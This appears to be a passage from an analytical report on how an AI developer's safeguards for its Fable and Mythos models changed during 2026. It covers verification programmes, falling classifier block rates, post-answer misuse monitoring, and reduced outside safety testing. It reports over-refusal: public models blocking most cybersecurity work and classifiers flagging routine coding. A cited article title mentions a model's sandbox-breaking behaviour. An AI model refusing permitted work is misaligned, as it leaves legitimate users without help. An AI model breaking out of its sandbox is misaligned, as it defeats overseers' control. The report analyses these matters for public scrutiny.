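Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) reports that by October the programme had three access levels, each with fewer blocks than the public models, which still blocked most cybersecurity work. A similar programme for the life sciences gives approved researchers a version of Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research.

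A verified professional avoids repeated interruptions by applying once and giving up some privacy. Everyone else remains restricted, including independent researchers and students who may struggle to show that they qualify. Location can also matter. In September, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, so a European hospital laboratory would have been excluded however good its reasons. Verification therefore reduces the total burden on legitimate users but concentrates the rest on those the developer can't or won't approve. It also makes approved accounts more valuable to thieves.

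Business customers without verification can use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. This gives some of the people left out the model's help with one defensive task, without unrestricted access to the model.

### Fewer blocks since August

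Anthropic has kept reducing the number of blocks with each new version of Fable.

| Change | Effect on blocking | Public evidence on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| July 1: new cybersecurity classifier | More flags in routine coding, by an unpublished amount | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases |
| August 7: new biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Anthropic's statement that it still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests |
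| September: Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session | No "critical-severity" jailbreak found in internal or outside tests |
| November: Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's statement that the safeguards are as robust as before |

The fall in August did not reverse the rise in July, because the fall concerned biology and the rise concerned cybersecurity. The cybersecurity safeguards became less restrictive only in September. The two later reductions of 60% don't measure quite the same thing, since the September figure covers sessions in Anthropic's coding tool and the November figure comes from early tests across three products. If they did, Fable 5.2 would block about 16% as many cybersecurity requests as Fable 5 had in August. Neither figure shows whether Fable 5.1 interrupted programmers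 less than Fable 5 had at its launch in June, before the July classifier added to the false positives.

Some of September's reduction came from Anthropic changing what it wanted to block. It began to let Fable 5.1 find software vulnerabilities, though still not develop exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, so within about three months Anthropic was allowing part of the behaviour that had led to the suspension. A developer can always reduce over-refusal by allowing more, and that may be sensible if other models already offer the same help, but it isn't evidence that a model can now be made robust with less loss of capability.

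More monitoring also allowed Anthropic to block less. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, in use since June, in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse after it has answered. On Fable 5, the method flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and helped Anthropic improve its classifiers. Because the assessment happens after Claude answers, a false positive doesn't interrupt the user, but the method can't stop an attacker from getting the answer.

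Monitoring brought a different burden because it required keeping business customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic admitted in June that this requirement carried "real costs" with those customers. In September it let eligible customers use Fable without the requirement while it prepared a system to store the data on the customers' own cloud infrastructure.

Anthropic may have kept Fable just as robust while making it less restrictive, but it has not published measurements that would let outsiders check. It also changed how it described its test results. At launch it said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, while in September it said that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity one. If "critical" means the same as on the draft scale, the September statement does not rule out jailbreaks one level below.

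Outside testing also became less complete. Two external organisations tested the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5.1, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated attacks. But the UK AI Security Institute reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).
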